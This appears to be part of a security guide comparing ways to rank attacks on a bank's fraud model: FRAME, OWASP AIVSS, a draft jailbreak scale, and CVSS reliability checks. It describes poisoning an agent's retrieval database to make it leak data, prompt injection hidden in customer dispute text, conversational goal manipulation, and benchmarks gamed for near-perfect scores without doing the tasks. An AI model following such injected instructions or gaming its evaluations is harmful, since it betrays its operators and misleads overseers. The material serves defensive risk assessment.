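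Eight experts in security and attacks on machine learning completed the questionnaire. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, where values above 0.6 count as strong. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.71 between pairs of experts. The final weights are averages over all eight experts, and an attack's severity is a weighted average of the attributes that define it. Greater harm and a higher success rate raise the score, and more demanding requirements lower it.

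### Why poisoning scored low

The experts gave the most weight to what the attacker needs, and less to harm and success rate. CVSS 3.1 instead gives impact more weight than ease of exploitation. Multiplying the experts' score by a likelihood would therefore double-count ease of attack even more than multiplying a CVSS score would.

They judged the deployed model's file the hardest thing to obtain. Training data and labels were also hard to obtain, while similar data from elsewhere was easy. They considered tampering and information leaks worse than denial of service. They also thought attacks would be far harder on systems that compare a new model with the old one on live data, as the bank does.

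Extraction by querying and two forms of evasion scored as the most severe attacks. One form of evasion learns from the model's yes-or-no decisions, and the other develops deceptive inputs on a stand-in model. All three attacks need little more than the ability to send inputs to the model. Poisoning scored low despite the harm it can do, because the attacker must be able to write to the training set.

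The experts' ranking is reasonable for a company that keeps its training data in an internal database, where an outsider would have to break in first. It doesn't suit the bank, where merchants influence both the training data and the labels. The ranking would place the merchant's attack lower because of an obstacle the merchant doesn't face.

The bank's team could correct for this by treating write access as already available to merchants. Poisoning would then rank higher, perhaps close to evasion, because the merchant would need only similar data, some knowledge of the task and a few queries besides that access. The poisoned data would still have to pass the data checks and the live trial. Poisoning affects every later decision, but this would raise its score only slightly because harm has so little weight.

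The evidence for the score is the agreement among the eight experts. Bitton and colleagues didn't compare it with attacks on real systems. The score is preferable to CVSS for comparing attacks on a model by how much access and knowledge they require, which is where CVSS is weakest. CVSS remains better for the registry flaw or unsafe loading. The questionnaire is available as a spreadsheet, so the bank could also ask its own staff to answer it for the bank's pipeline.

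### How FRAME calculates risk

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) starts from a particular system and attacker, so it can account for a merchant's unusual access. Someone who knows the system answers 33 questions. Eleven cover how much various harms would matter, 18 cover what the attacker can do and which defences exist, and four cover the model and its data. A language model rewrites the questions to fit the system, so that people without expertise in attacks on machine learning can answer them.

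FRAME then scores nearly 80 variants of evasion, poisoning, extraction and other attacks. An expert-built table lists the conditions that each attack depends on (its feasibility factors) and the harms it causes. The answers give each factor and each harm a score from 0 to 1, where a higher factor score means an easier attack. In slightly simplified notation, the calculation is:

```
Feasibility = product of the scores of all the factors the attack needs

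Normalised feasibility = (log(Feasibility + ε) − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Likelihood = Normalised feasibility × Success rate

Overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)

Impact (as printed) = (1 − harm 1) × (1 − harm 2) × ...

Risk = min(10 × Overall likelihood × Impact, 10)
```

"Lowest" and "highest" are the logarithms for the least and most feasible attacks on the list, and ε is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The success rate comes from published research. FRAME calculates feasibility and likelihood separately for digital attacks, such as sending inputs through an API, and physical ones, such as placing an object in front of a camera. It then combines the digital and physical results in the same way as two independent attack paths.

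Some attacks get a score of zero regardless of the formula. For instance, a card thief cannot carry out an attack that uses the model's scores, because the thief never sees them. Attacks that require full knowledge of the model also get zero unless the attacker has that knowledge or can observe the model's internal workings.

### The error in the impact equation

The printed impact equation gives lower values for worse harms, although Shapira and colleagues write that impact should increase with the number and severity of the harms. For example, FRAME links a poisoning attack that degrades the whole model to three harms: slower predictions, costlier training and wrong outputs for everyone. If the bank scores these at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the equation gives an impact of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.096. A harm with the maximum score of 1 would reduce the impact to zero.

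The intended equation was probably:

```
Impact = 1 − (1 − harm 1) × (1 − harm 2) × ...
```

This gives 0.904 for the same attack and has the same form as the overall likelihood in FRAME and the impact sub-score in CVSS. The only reason for doubt is that a risk score calculated this way can never exceed 10, so the cap in the last equation would be unnecessary.

FRAME's published results also suggest that the mistake is only in the printed equation. Evasion causes just one of the listed harms, wrong outputs for inputs the attacker chooses, and evasion scored 7.48 on two of the systems tested. Under the printed equation, a score of 7.48 would require the owners to have rated that harm at about 0.25 or less, but the owners of both systems stressed how severe these attacks would be. The software therefore probably used a correct version, but a team that builds its own spreadsheet from the paper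 would get the ranking badly wrong.

### FRAME applied to the dishonest merchant

The next table applies FRAME to the bank's merchant, who can see fraud scores and send fraud reports. All the inputs are invented for illustration. The calculation assumes that evasion is the most feasible attack on the list and that the least feasible one has a feasibility of 0.001. Only digital attacks apply.

| Step | Evasion | Extraction | Poisoning |
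|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.384 | 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.307 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.059 |
| Normalised feasibility | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Success rate | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Impact (corrected) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Risk score | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Risk score with the printed equation | 2.8 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

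The evasion factors are how easily the merchant can submit payments, how weak the checks on live payments are, how little the bank relies on hand-made features, and how much the merchant sees of the model's output. Extraction also needs data similar to the bank's. Poisoning depends on eight factors, including the ability to change training data and labels, the strength of the data checks, how often the bank retrains, and whether it tests new models on live payments.

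Poisoning ranks second here, ahead of extraction, though it would rank last under the printed equation. The attack has many requirements, but the merchant meets most of them, and the bank considers the harm severe.

However, poisoning and evasion could switch places in this order even if neither attack changed. If the least feasible attack on the list had a feasibility of 0.000001 instead of 0.001, poisoning would score 4.6 and overtake evasion, which would stay at 4.2. If any attack on the list has a factor scored at zero, ε sets the lowest value, so this arbitrary constant could determine which attack the bank deals with first.

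The normalisation also makes it hard to compare systems or measure progress. The most feasible attack always gets 1, even on a well-defended system. If a new defence halved the feasibility of every attack, the scores would barely change. The team should therefore use FRAME to rank attacks on one system, and use the unnormalised feasibility to see whether that system's defences have improved.

### Where FRAME's success rates come from

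Shapira and colleagues built a database of attacks from papers published since 2010 in prominent journals and conferences. They used GPT-4o to extract the type of attack, the model, the dataset and the success rate from each paper. FRAME searches the database for attacks that match the system being assessed. If it finds an exact match, it uses only that. Otherwise it relaxes the criteria step by step and averages the matches, giving closer ones more weight.

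The researchers tested the extraction by checking 50 randomly chosen records by hand, and found an average accuracy of 0.8. With a sample of that size, the true average could be as much as 0.11 higher or lower. The average also doesn't show which details were wrong. An error in a paper's title wouldn't affect the attack's risk score, but recording a success rate of 0.6 as 0.9 would raise the score by half.

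For the bank, a poor match could matter more than an extraction error. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in the database and cybersecurity for 21%. Since published attacks on tree-based models are scarce, the bank's classifier might get a success rate drawn largely from image experiments. An attacker can slightly alter thousands of pixels in an image, whereas a card thief can change only a few details of a payment and still use it to make a purchase.

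Even a close match comes from a laboratory, where researchers can usually send a model as many queries as they like. The bank may notice or block repeated attempts. Papers on failed attacks are also less likely to appear in prominent journals. The experts who reviewed FRAME raised part of this problem and suggested adding a question about the number of queries an attack needs.

The published rates are a reasonable starting point when the bank has nothing better, but they probably overstate an attacker's chances. The team should replace them with its own test results as soon as it has some. It would also have to estimate how often anyone attempts each attack, because FRAME's likelihood covers only whether an attempt would succeed.

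### Results on six systems

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems that organisations were already using.

| System | Highest-ranked attack and score | Highest-ranked poisoning attack | Experts' rating of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of product reviews | Evasion, 6.0 | None in the top five | 9/10 |
| Malware detection in email | Evasion, 7.5 | None in the top five | 9/10 |
| Traffic steering in a mobile network | Poisoning, 7.0 | First, 7.0 | 10/10 |
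| Ranking of product images | Evasion, 7.5 | Third, 4.7 | 8/10 |
| Allocation of satellite beams | Evasion, 7.4 | Second, 6.4 | 10/10 |
| Relevance of products to searches | Evasion, 6.0 | Third, 3.7 | 8/10 |

The first results chart for the review system matches the scores to the wrong attacks, so the numbers here come from the written description.

The traffic-steering system most resembles the bank's. It decides how to share a network's capacity among phones and other devices, and it retrains on the data they send. An attacker who controls some devices can send normal-looking traffic that contains a hidden pattern. Once the model has learned from that traffic, the same pattern makes it give the attacker's devices priority. The gang does much the same thing when it runs honest-looking payments through its own merchant.

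The developers and researchers who had answered the questionnaire largely agreed that the five attacks FRAME ranked highest were the most significant risks. Three experts in attacks on machine learning then discussed each system and rated FRAME's ranking, giving it an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy.

These ratings show that specialists find FRAME's rankings plausible, but they are weak evidence that the rankings are accurate. The developers agreed with a list that depended partly on their own answers about harm. The experts saw the list before giving their opinions, and people tend to justify a ranking they have already seen. Asking the experts to rank the attacks before seeing the list would have been a stronger test. Nobody carried out the attacks on the six systems to see which ones worked.

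FRAME can also estimate the effect of adversarial retraining, in which developers train a model on deceptive inputs so that it learns to resist them. It multiplies the old risk score by the attack's success rate after retraining. For example, if the score was 6.0 and the attack now succeeds 30% of the time, the new score is 1.8.

That exaggerates the benefit, because the old score already includes a success rate. If the attack used to succeed 75% of the time, its likelihood has fallen to 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4 of the original, and the new score should be 2.4. An attack that succeeded 30% of the time both before and after would appear to become 70% less risky. The bank should divide by the old success rate before it uses this formula.

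FRAME is preferable to CVSS when a team wants a ranked list of attacks on one model and has no specialist to write it. It distinguishes attackers who see the model's scores from those who see only its decisions, and it considers retraining and data checks, none of which CVSS records. FRAME and CVSS scores shouldn't go in the same column because, although both run from 0 to 10, only FRAME's include likelihood.

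### AIVSS, an extension of CVSS for AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as email, databases or a command line. OWASP's AIVSS raises the CVSS score of a flaw according to how much freedom the agent has, because an agent can make an ordinary flaw more dangerous. For instance, a flaw that exposes a database is worse if the agent can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

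OWASP released version 0.8 of AIVSS on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). Version 0.5 is still available, so teams should check for a newer version before they start and record which one they use.

The assessor first scores the flaw with CVSS version 4.0. Scores from version 3.1 cannot be used because that version lacks separate metrics for harm to subsequent systems. The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors.

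| Factor | When it scores a full 1 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts on live or critical systems without human approval |
| Tools | It has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud services |
| Language | Instructions in ordinary language directly determine what it does |
| Context | It bases its decisions on a wide range of information about its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies a lot and has only weak limits |
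| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it took an action |
| Persistence | It keeps long-term memory from one session to the next |
| Identity | It can take on different roles or permissions as it works |
| Multi-agent | It works with many other agents in complex ways |
| Self-modification | It can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The sum of the factors goes into two equations:

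```
Uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (Sum of factors / 10) × Threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + Uplift) × Mitigation factor
```

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if attack code or a detailed description exists, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The default is 0.97, because OWASP argues that a written description of an attack on an agent is nearly as good as a working attack. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial defences, and 0.67 for strong, tested defences.

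### A poisoning example in AIVSS

In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the database that a public relations AI agent consults before writing, adding false material that leads the agent to leak internal information. The CVSS base score is only 5.8 because the attack is complex and requires high privileges and access to the local network.

| Factors | Score for each | Total |
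|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, language, context, opacity, persistence, self-modification | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Tools, non-determinism, multi-agent | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Identity | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 7.5 |

```
Uplift = (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06
AIVSS  = (5.8 + 3.06) × 1 = 8.86, which rounds to 8.9
```

The full mark for self-modification is hard to justify. The stated reason is that the agent changes its own knowledge by retrieving documents, but OWASP's own definition requires the agent to alter its tools or control flow, or to write and run code. The employee changed the database, and the agent only read it. Scoring that factor 0 would lower the result to 8.4, which is still "high". One disputed factor therefore matters less here than a disputed CVSS metric did for evasion.

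In the example, an agent reads the documents while it works, so the false material takes effect as soon as the agent retrieves it. At the bank, poisoned payments have no effect until the next weekly retraining. The company could fix the problem by deleting the false documents, but the bank would have to remove the payments and retrain the model.

### How much AIVSS changes a ranking

Across the ten examples, CVSS base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, while AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10. Under AIVSS, seven of the ten are "critical" and three are "high"; under CVSS alone, three would be critical. OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equal, so a team using AIVSS to rank these ten findings would give seven of them equal top priority.

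Only one pair of flaws in OWASP's examples clearly changes places when AIVSS is applied, although OWASP expects that AIVSS can reorder findings considerably. A failure that spreads between agents (CVSS 7.1) overtakes impersonation with a faked identity (CVSS 7.4). If several flaws have the same factor scores, threat multiplier and mitigation factor, AIVSS cannot reverse their CVSS order, because it raises each score by the same fraction of the difference between that score and 10. AIVSS is therefore more useful for comparing similar flaws in different agents than different flaws in one agent.

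The most helpful feature of AIVSS is its list of factors, which helps owners decide what to change. In the example with the lowest base score, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goals through conversation. The attack scores 2.1 under CVSS and 7.1 under AIVSS. There may be nothing to patch, but the owner could stop the assistant from remembering earlier sessions. That would reduce the persistence factor from 1 to 0.5 and the AIVSS score to 6.7, or "medium".

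The same example wrongly counts the attacker's own conversation with the assistant as user interaction under CVSS, as Llama did in Mansour Bahar and Wazan's trial. This error lowers the base score, so part of the large uplift makes up for it.

The mitigation factor also needs care because it multiplies the whole score. Strong defences have a factor of 0.67, which reduces even a 10 to 6.7. A compromised software library that gives an attacker full control of the host scores 9.7, but 6.5 if the assessor claims strong mitigation. The bank should accept such a claim only if somebody has tested the defences against that particular attack. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

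The evidence behind AIVSS is thin so far. In December 2025 the project surveyed its own contributors about the relative severity of its ten risk categories. They ranked access-control failures highest and manipulation of an agent's goals close behind, but goal manipulation has the lowest score in AIVSS's worked examples. Failures that spread between agents ranked near the bottom of the survey but score 9.4 in the examples. The examples describe particular scenarios, so the two lists needn't match, but the survey gives the formula little support.

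AIVSS is worth using alongside CVSS when a flaw affects an agent that can act without approval. The fraud classifier has no tools, doesn't follow instructions in ordinary language and can't change its own code, so AIVSS would add little to its scores. AIVSS would be more useful if the bank introduced an agent to read customers' disputes and label payments. A fraudster could then hide instructions in the text of a dispute, and the damage would depend on what the agent could do.

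### A draft scale for jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework in autumn 2026. The draft grades jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria: capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The comment period closes on 21 December 2026, so the scale could still change.

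CVSS is poorly suited to jailbreaks because the main danger is often what a person can do with the model's answer. The model's owner may lose no data and suffer no interruption, so the analyst has little to enter under confidentiality, integrity or availability. A scale with a criterion for capability gain covers this danger more directly, but it is not useful for the fraud classifier, which has no safety rules to bypass.

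### Choosing a system for the bank

| System | What it scores | How it treats likelihood | Validation | When to prefer it to CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity score (2021) | Techniques for attacking models | Includes ease of attack and success rate, but not how often anyone tries | Agreement among eight experts | Comparing attacks by the access and knowledge they need |
| FRAME (2025) | Attacks by one type of attacker on one system | Feasibility multiplied by published success rates | Opinions of system owners and three experts on six systems | Ranking attacks on a model without a specialist |
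| AIVSS v0.8 (2026) | Flaws in AI agents | A multiplier for the maturity of the attack | Worked examples and a survey of contributors | Adjusting a CVSS score for an agent's powers |
| Jailbreak Rating Framework (draft, 2026) | Jailbreaks | Grades for ease of deployment and ease of discovery | Draft open for comment | Grading ways around a model's safety rules |

For the fraud classifier, the 2021 severity score would rank poisoning last of the three attacks on the model, as CVSS does. FRAME ranked it second in the illustrative calculation, and a small change in the assumptions moved it to first.

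Most of the disagreement is about whether an outsider can write to the training data. The experts assumed this is difficult, while FRAME has its users assess it. At the bank, merchants can write to the data in their normal business, so FRAME's higher ranking is more believable, even though the exact score isn't. The team should keep the CVSS score of 5.3 for poisoning in its records, add a note that merchants already have the necessary access, and test how many false fraud reports it takes to change the model's decisions.

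## Checking whether the scores are reliable

The bank's ranking depends on metric values that its team had to choose and on likelihoods invented for this example. An assessor can check such a ranking in four steps, starting with the one that takes the least work.

| Check | What the assessor does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Recalculates each score from its vector | The stored score is different |
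| Agreement | Has two people score the same findings separately | They choose different values, and the difference changes a severity rating or the ranking |
| Sensitivity | Changes each doubtful metric and likelihood | The order changes within the range that the team considers plausible |
| Measurement | Attacks a copy of the model | The results contradict an assumption behind a score or likelihood |

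The arithmetic check takes minutes and is most useful when a language model supplied the score. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Dixit, Dong and Li (2026) had a small model generate both a vector and a score for each of 2,000 CVEs. The score matched the one calculated from the model's own vector in only 3.4% of cases. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) also describes two larger models that gave a score of 9.8 for a vector that scores 10.0. The bank should take only the vector from a language model and calculate the score with the formula.

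### Agreement between two people

To check agreement, two people score each finding from the same description without seeing each other's work. They should then compare vectors, because different vectors can produce the same score. In the bank's list, evasion and extraction both score 6.5, but evasion causes a loss of integrity and extraction causes a loss of confidentiality.

A high percentage of matching values can hide important disagreements. If two scorers differ on five of the 40 metric values in five findings, they still agree on 88%. But if all five differences concern the attacks on the model, the scorers may disagree about most of what matters.

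Professionals often disagree about CVSS scores. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four security problems each. The table shows their agreement as Finn's coefficient, which is 1 if everyone chooses the same value and about 0 if the answers vary as much as random choices would.

| Problem | Metric | Answers | Finn's coefficient |
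|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious document opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | About 60% Local, 40% Network | 0.21 |
| Malicious content opened in Google Chrome | Attack Vector | About 70% Network, 30% Local | 0.33 |
| Website flaw that needs the victim to click a malicious link | User Interaction | 76% Required | 0.25 |
| Website flaw that affects anyone who visits the page | User Interaction | 58% Required | 0.02 |
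| Five different flaws | Scope | About 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The researchers picked these metrics because experts had called them troublesome, so agreement on a typical metric may be higher. Still, the Acrobat flaw closely resembles the bank's unsafe loading of model files. FIRST's guidance sets the attack vector to Local for both, but two in five professionals chose Network for Acrobat. Choosing Network for unsafe loading would raise its score from 7.8 to 8.8.

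The same person may also score the same problem differently at different times. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the same problems, and 68% changed the severity rating of at least one. A score that differs from last year's is therefore weak evidence that anything in the pipeline has changed.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read them. Both of the bank's scorers should have FIRST's guide open while they score, because two people can easily agree on a wrong answer. For example, 57% thought the Availability metric covers data as well as the running of the service. Two scorers who shared that belief might both give poisoning an availability impact it shouldn't have.

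The assessor should also ask for a written reason for each value, because this makes it harder to choose values just to get a desired score. One participant admitted to choosing Physical for Attack Vector to force a low score.

Organisations also disagree on scores. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, studied 44,180 CVEs that both the NVD and a numbering authority had scored. For 73% of the authorities, the median vector differed from the NVD's on at least one metric. Vendors that disagreed with the NVD tended to score higher, by about 1.2 points after adjusting for other factors.

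Some of these differences are justified. A company that ships a product with extra protection switched on can fairly score a flaw lower than the original developer does. The assessor should find out why two scores differ before treating either as a mistake.

### Language models as second scorers

A language model would be a quick second scorer, but the evidence for using one is mixed. In *Can LLMs Classify CVEs?*, Marchiori, Donadel and Conti (2025) tested how well language models derive CVSS vectors from CVE descriptions. According to *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026), they compared seven language models with simpler classifiers that used three embedding models. The language models did better than the classifiers on Attack Vector and Attack Complexity but worse on the three impact metrics. Feng and colleagues report that even the best language model was right less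 than half the time on Privileges Required and Availability.

Later models improved on this. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, gave six models the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs. GPT-5 was the most accurate, averaging 79% across the metrics, compared with 57% for always choosing the most common value.

| Metric | GPT-5 | Always choosing the most common value |
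|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 88% | 73% |
| Attack Complexity | 85% | 84% |
| Privileges Required | 72% | 50% |
| User Interaction | 89% | 63% |
| Scope | 77% | 68% |
| Confidentiality | 76% | 45% |
| Integrity | 78% | 37% |
| Availability | 68% | 40% |

GPT-5 was barely better at scoring Attack Complexity than a baseline that always answers "Low". When scoring evasion and extraction attacks, the bank's team found this metric one of the hardest to settle.

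At 79% accuracy per metric, many vectors will also contain at least one error. If the errors were independent, all eight metrics would be right only about 15% of the time. Errors tend to cluster, so the real figure is probably higher. Dixit and colleagues trained a small model on CVEs from 2022 and 2023, then tested it on 36,325 from 2024. The model got every metric right for 48.8% of them and all but one right for another 25.5%. It also produced a score of 9.8 about twice as often as the NVD had.

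Asking several models doesn't help much, because they tend to fail on the same CVEs. Jafarikhah and colleagues tested six models, and for 28.7% of the CVEs all six were wrong about Availability. Combining the models' answers raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point. These shared errors are another reason to discount the agreement between language models in Mansour Bahar and Wazan's trial.

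The bank would have to write its own descriptions of evasion, extraction and poisoning, and a longer description can introduce new errors. Feng and colleagues gave eight models 240 full reports from researchers who had found software flaws and agreed scores with the vendors. At best, a model gave the right severity rating for 49.6% of reports, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium". The models scored too high much more often than too low. They tended to score possible harm as if it had been demonstrated, and to score missing information as the worst case. If the bank wrote that poisoning "could let a gang use stolen cards freely", a model might score that outcome as if it had been demonstrated.

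Clear rules seem to help language models assign CVSS scores more accurately. Mirtaheri, Majd and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Driven Large Language Models for Automating CVSS Score Prediction*, turned the CVSS definitions into step-by-step questions and put them in the prompt. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 82.6% in a test with 100 CVEs per metric. The researchers had refined the questions on real CVEs, so the gain might be smaller on unusual findings such as the bank's.

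Most of these models are at least a year old, and current ones may well do better. But no model can recover a fact that the description leaves out. For now, the bank can ask a model which values look doubtful and why, but it shouldn't count the model's vector as the second opinion.

### How far the likelihood of evasion can fall

Disagreements that survive discussion go into the sensitivity check. In the bank's ranking, extraction has a base score of 6.5 and a likelihood of 0.30, which gives 1.95. Evasion leads with 6.5 × 0.60 = 3.90. Extraction overtakes it when evasion's likelihood falls below this value:

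```
Break-even likelihood = (0.30 × 6.5) / base score for evasion
```

With evasion at 6.5, the break-even likelihood is 0.30, so the order would change only if the team's estimate were twice the true likelihood. With evasion at 5.3, the break-even likelihood is 1.95 / 5.3, or about 0.37. The table covers the full range of scores the team could defend.

| Base score for evasion | Values that produce it | Score × 0.60 | Extraction overtakes below |
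|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | No privileges required, Scope Changed | 5.16 | 0.23 |
| 6.5 | The team's choice | 3.90 | 0.30 |
| 5.3 | High complexity | 3.18 | 0.37 |
| 4.3 | Low integrity impact | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| 3.1 | High complexity and Low integrity impact | 1.86 | 0.63 |

In the last row, extraction already ranks first at the team's own estimate of 0.60. Evasion therefore stays first after any single change in the table, but not when the two least severe choices are combined.

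Changing one number at a time can miss combinations of changes that reverse a ranking. Suppose evasion's CVSS score changes to 5.3, its likelihood to 0.45, and extraction's likelihood to 0.40. Evasion's risk is then 2.39 and extraction's is 2.60, an order that is reversed only when all three changes are made together. This combination is plausible because an evasion method that often fails deserves both a High complexity rating and a lower likelihood.

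Multiplying likelihood by the impact sub-score removes part of this problem. Evasion and extraction both have an impact sub-score of 3.6, so the break-even stays at 0.30 whether attack complexity is Low or High.

The bottom of the ranking is much less stable. With base scores, unsafe loading overtakes poisoning if its likelihood rises from 0.10 to about 0.14, and the registry flaw overtakes unsafe loading if its likelihood rises from 0.05 to 0.08. Nobody could estimate likelihoods that precisely for this bank. The team should report the three findings as tied, or look for evidence that would help rank them.

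### Testing the bank's own model

The team can replace some of its assumptions with measurements by attacking a copy of the classifier on an isolated machine.

| Measurement | A possible test | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Take confirmed frauds that the classifier blocked, have a tester split or alter the payments, and count how many attempts get through | The Low complexity rating for evasion, and part of its likelihood |
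| Query cost | Train copies on 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 scored payments, and compare each copy with the original on new payments | Whether a merchant could extract a useful model before anyone noticed |
| Persistence | Add false fraud reports to a copy of the training data, retrain, then continue the weekly retraining without adding more | How many reports poisoning needs, and how long its effect lasts |

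The tester should have only the attacker's access, so someone playing the card thief mustn't see the fraud scores. The test should include the bank's other defences, such as blocking a card after a refusal, because a thief has to get past those too. It makes sense to begin with simple tricks like splitting payments, which real criminals are more likely to use than methods that need the model's gradients.

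The choice of test data also matters. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) warn in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* that subtle mistakes can undermine learning-based security systems. The bank could easily make one by testing on payments that were in the training set. It should use payments made after the training data ends, much as Dixit and colleagues tested on CVEs from a later year.

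The results may contradict the team's assumptions in either direction. If a copy trained on 1,000 queries is nearly as good as the original, extraction is easier than the team thought, and its likelihood should rise. It would overtake evasion at 0.60. For poisoning, the length of the training window matters a great deal. Unless somebody removes them, false reports remain in the data for about 13 retrainings if the bank trains on the past 13 weeks of payments, and about 52 if it trains on the past year.

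The bank still needs its fraud records to estimate how often people attempt each attack.

### Why a failed attack doesn't show that the risk is low

Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts at evasion and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, roughly 30 independent attempts in a year would give a 60% chance of at least one success. The test result would therefore be compatible with the team's initial likelihood of 0.60.

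That calculation covers only the method the tester used. A fraudster may think of another, or spend months on the problem when the tester had a week. The bank also retrains its model every week, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

Gary McGraw co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a donor-funded research organisation. In BIML's *New BIML Research Finds Critical Flaws in AI Security Measurement* (2026), he calls penetration testing of ordinary software, in which hired testers try to break into a system, a "badness-ometer", because a successful attack shows that something is wrong but a failed one does not show that the system is secure.

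An attack that fails in testing is more informative if the team first tries it on a deliberately weakened copy of the model. If the attack fails there too, the test is probably faulty. If it succeeds only on the weakened copy, the team has some evidence that the defences work against that method and could reasonably lower the estimated likelihood a little.

### The argument that nothing measures AI security

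*No Security Meter for AI* (2026), by McGraw and three co-authors at the Berryville Institute, goes further and argues that no existing tool measures whether an AI system is secure. It mainly criticizes benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Once a benchmark is public, its contents can leak into training data. Benchmarks also tend to measure narrow performance instead of general ability. The paper cites UC Berkeley research in which eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing any tasks.

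Security is harder still to measure because it is a property of a whole system. A model may be good at finding flaws in other software and still be easy to attack itself. The institute compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on penetration testing. Over the following decades, companies added code analysis and design reviews, and eventually began to assess how they built software. The institute expects AI to follow a similar path. In the meantime, it recommends finding out which checks reliably reduce risk, studying the internals of models, and controlling where training data comes from.

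The point about whole systems applies to the bank's ranking. Five scores for five findings can't show how secure the whole pipeline is, partly because nobody knows what the team failed to list. The criticism of benchmarks doesn't apply directly, because the ranking has no standard test that a model could memorise.

The bank still has to decide where to spend its money, and a rough ranking can help as long as nobody reads it as a security rating. The team needs to know only whether evasion deserves attention before extraction, and the sensitivity check shows how wrong its estimates could be before that order changed. Writing the ranking down also lets others criticize its assumptions, which they can't do with an expert's unexplained hunch. The institute's advice is consistent with this use, since the institute accepts benchmarks for comparing models on specific tasks.

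About 80% of the practitioners in Wunder and colleagues' survey found CVSS useful despite its inconsistencies. One described it as "rough guidance" for setting priorities, while another complained that it gave a "veneer of objectivity" to the scorer's own opinion. The survey doesn't prove that CVSS improves decisions, and a precise-looking number can make a poor guess more persuasive.

On balance, the reply is right for the bank. The ranking is a good enough reason to test evasion first, but it doesn't justify telling the board that the classifier is secure, or that a 40% fall in the scores means a 40% fall in risk. The institute's advice on training data is also worth following regardless of the ranking, because merchants' fraud reports go into the bank's training set.

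### When to score again

An annual review is too slow for a pipeline that changes during the year, so the team should rescore the affected findings after each change.

| Change | Example at the bank | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| New data source | It buys merchant risk data from a supplier | Who can write to the training data, and the likelihood of poisoning |
| New retraining method | It retrains daily, or approves new models automatically | Persistence, and User Interaction for unsafe loading |
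| New tool access | The model can now unblock cards as well as score payments | The impact of every attack on the model |
| New catalogue release | ATLAS adds a technique or changes a maturity grade | The mapping, and any likelihood that relied on the old grade |

A new catalogue release doesn't change a CVSS score by itself. Weekly retraining can make old measurements out of date, but it doesn't require a full review each time. The bank could run a small, fixed set of attacks on each retrained model and repeat the full tests if the success rate jumps.

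Anyone rescoring a finding should use the reasons for the original score as well as the score itself. Without those reasons, the team can't tell a real change in risk from ordinary inconsistency between scorers.

### What to report beside each number

Each score needs a vector, a scorer, a date, the evidence and a range. The next table shows a possible entry for evasion. The test result, dates and likelihood range are invented for illustration.

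| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score and vector | 6.5, CVSS 3.1, AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N |
| Scorers | A fraud analyst and a security engineer, who disagreed on Integrity |
| Date | Scored on 1 December 2026, for the model trained on 29 November |
| Evidence | 114 of 120 attempts at splitting a blocked payment got through |
| Range | Score 4.3 to 8.6, likelihood 0.40 to 0.75 |
| Effect on the ranking | First, unless the score is near 4.3 and the likelihood is below 0.45 |

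The attack's measured success rate of 95% supports a Low rating for attack complexity, so 3.1 is no longer a plausible score. It is still unclear what counts as harm to integrity, what privileges the thief needs and where the Scope boundary lies. More testing won't settle these questions, but a written rule would at least make the bank's own scores consistent.

The scorer's name matters for published scores too, because vendors and the NVD often differ. The date also matters, because the NVD sometimes revises a vector after publishing it. Dixit and colleagues dealt with these revisions by using a single dated copy of the database, and the bank can do the same for each review.

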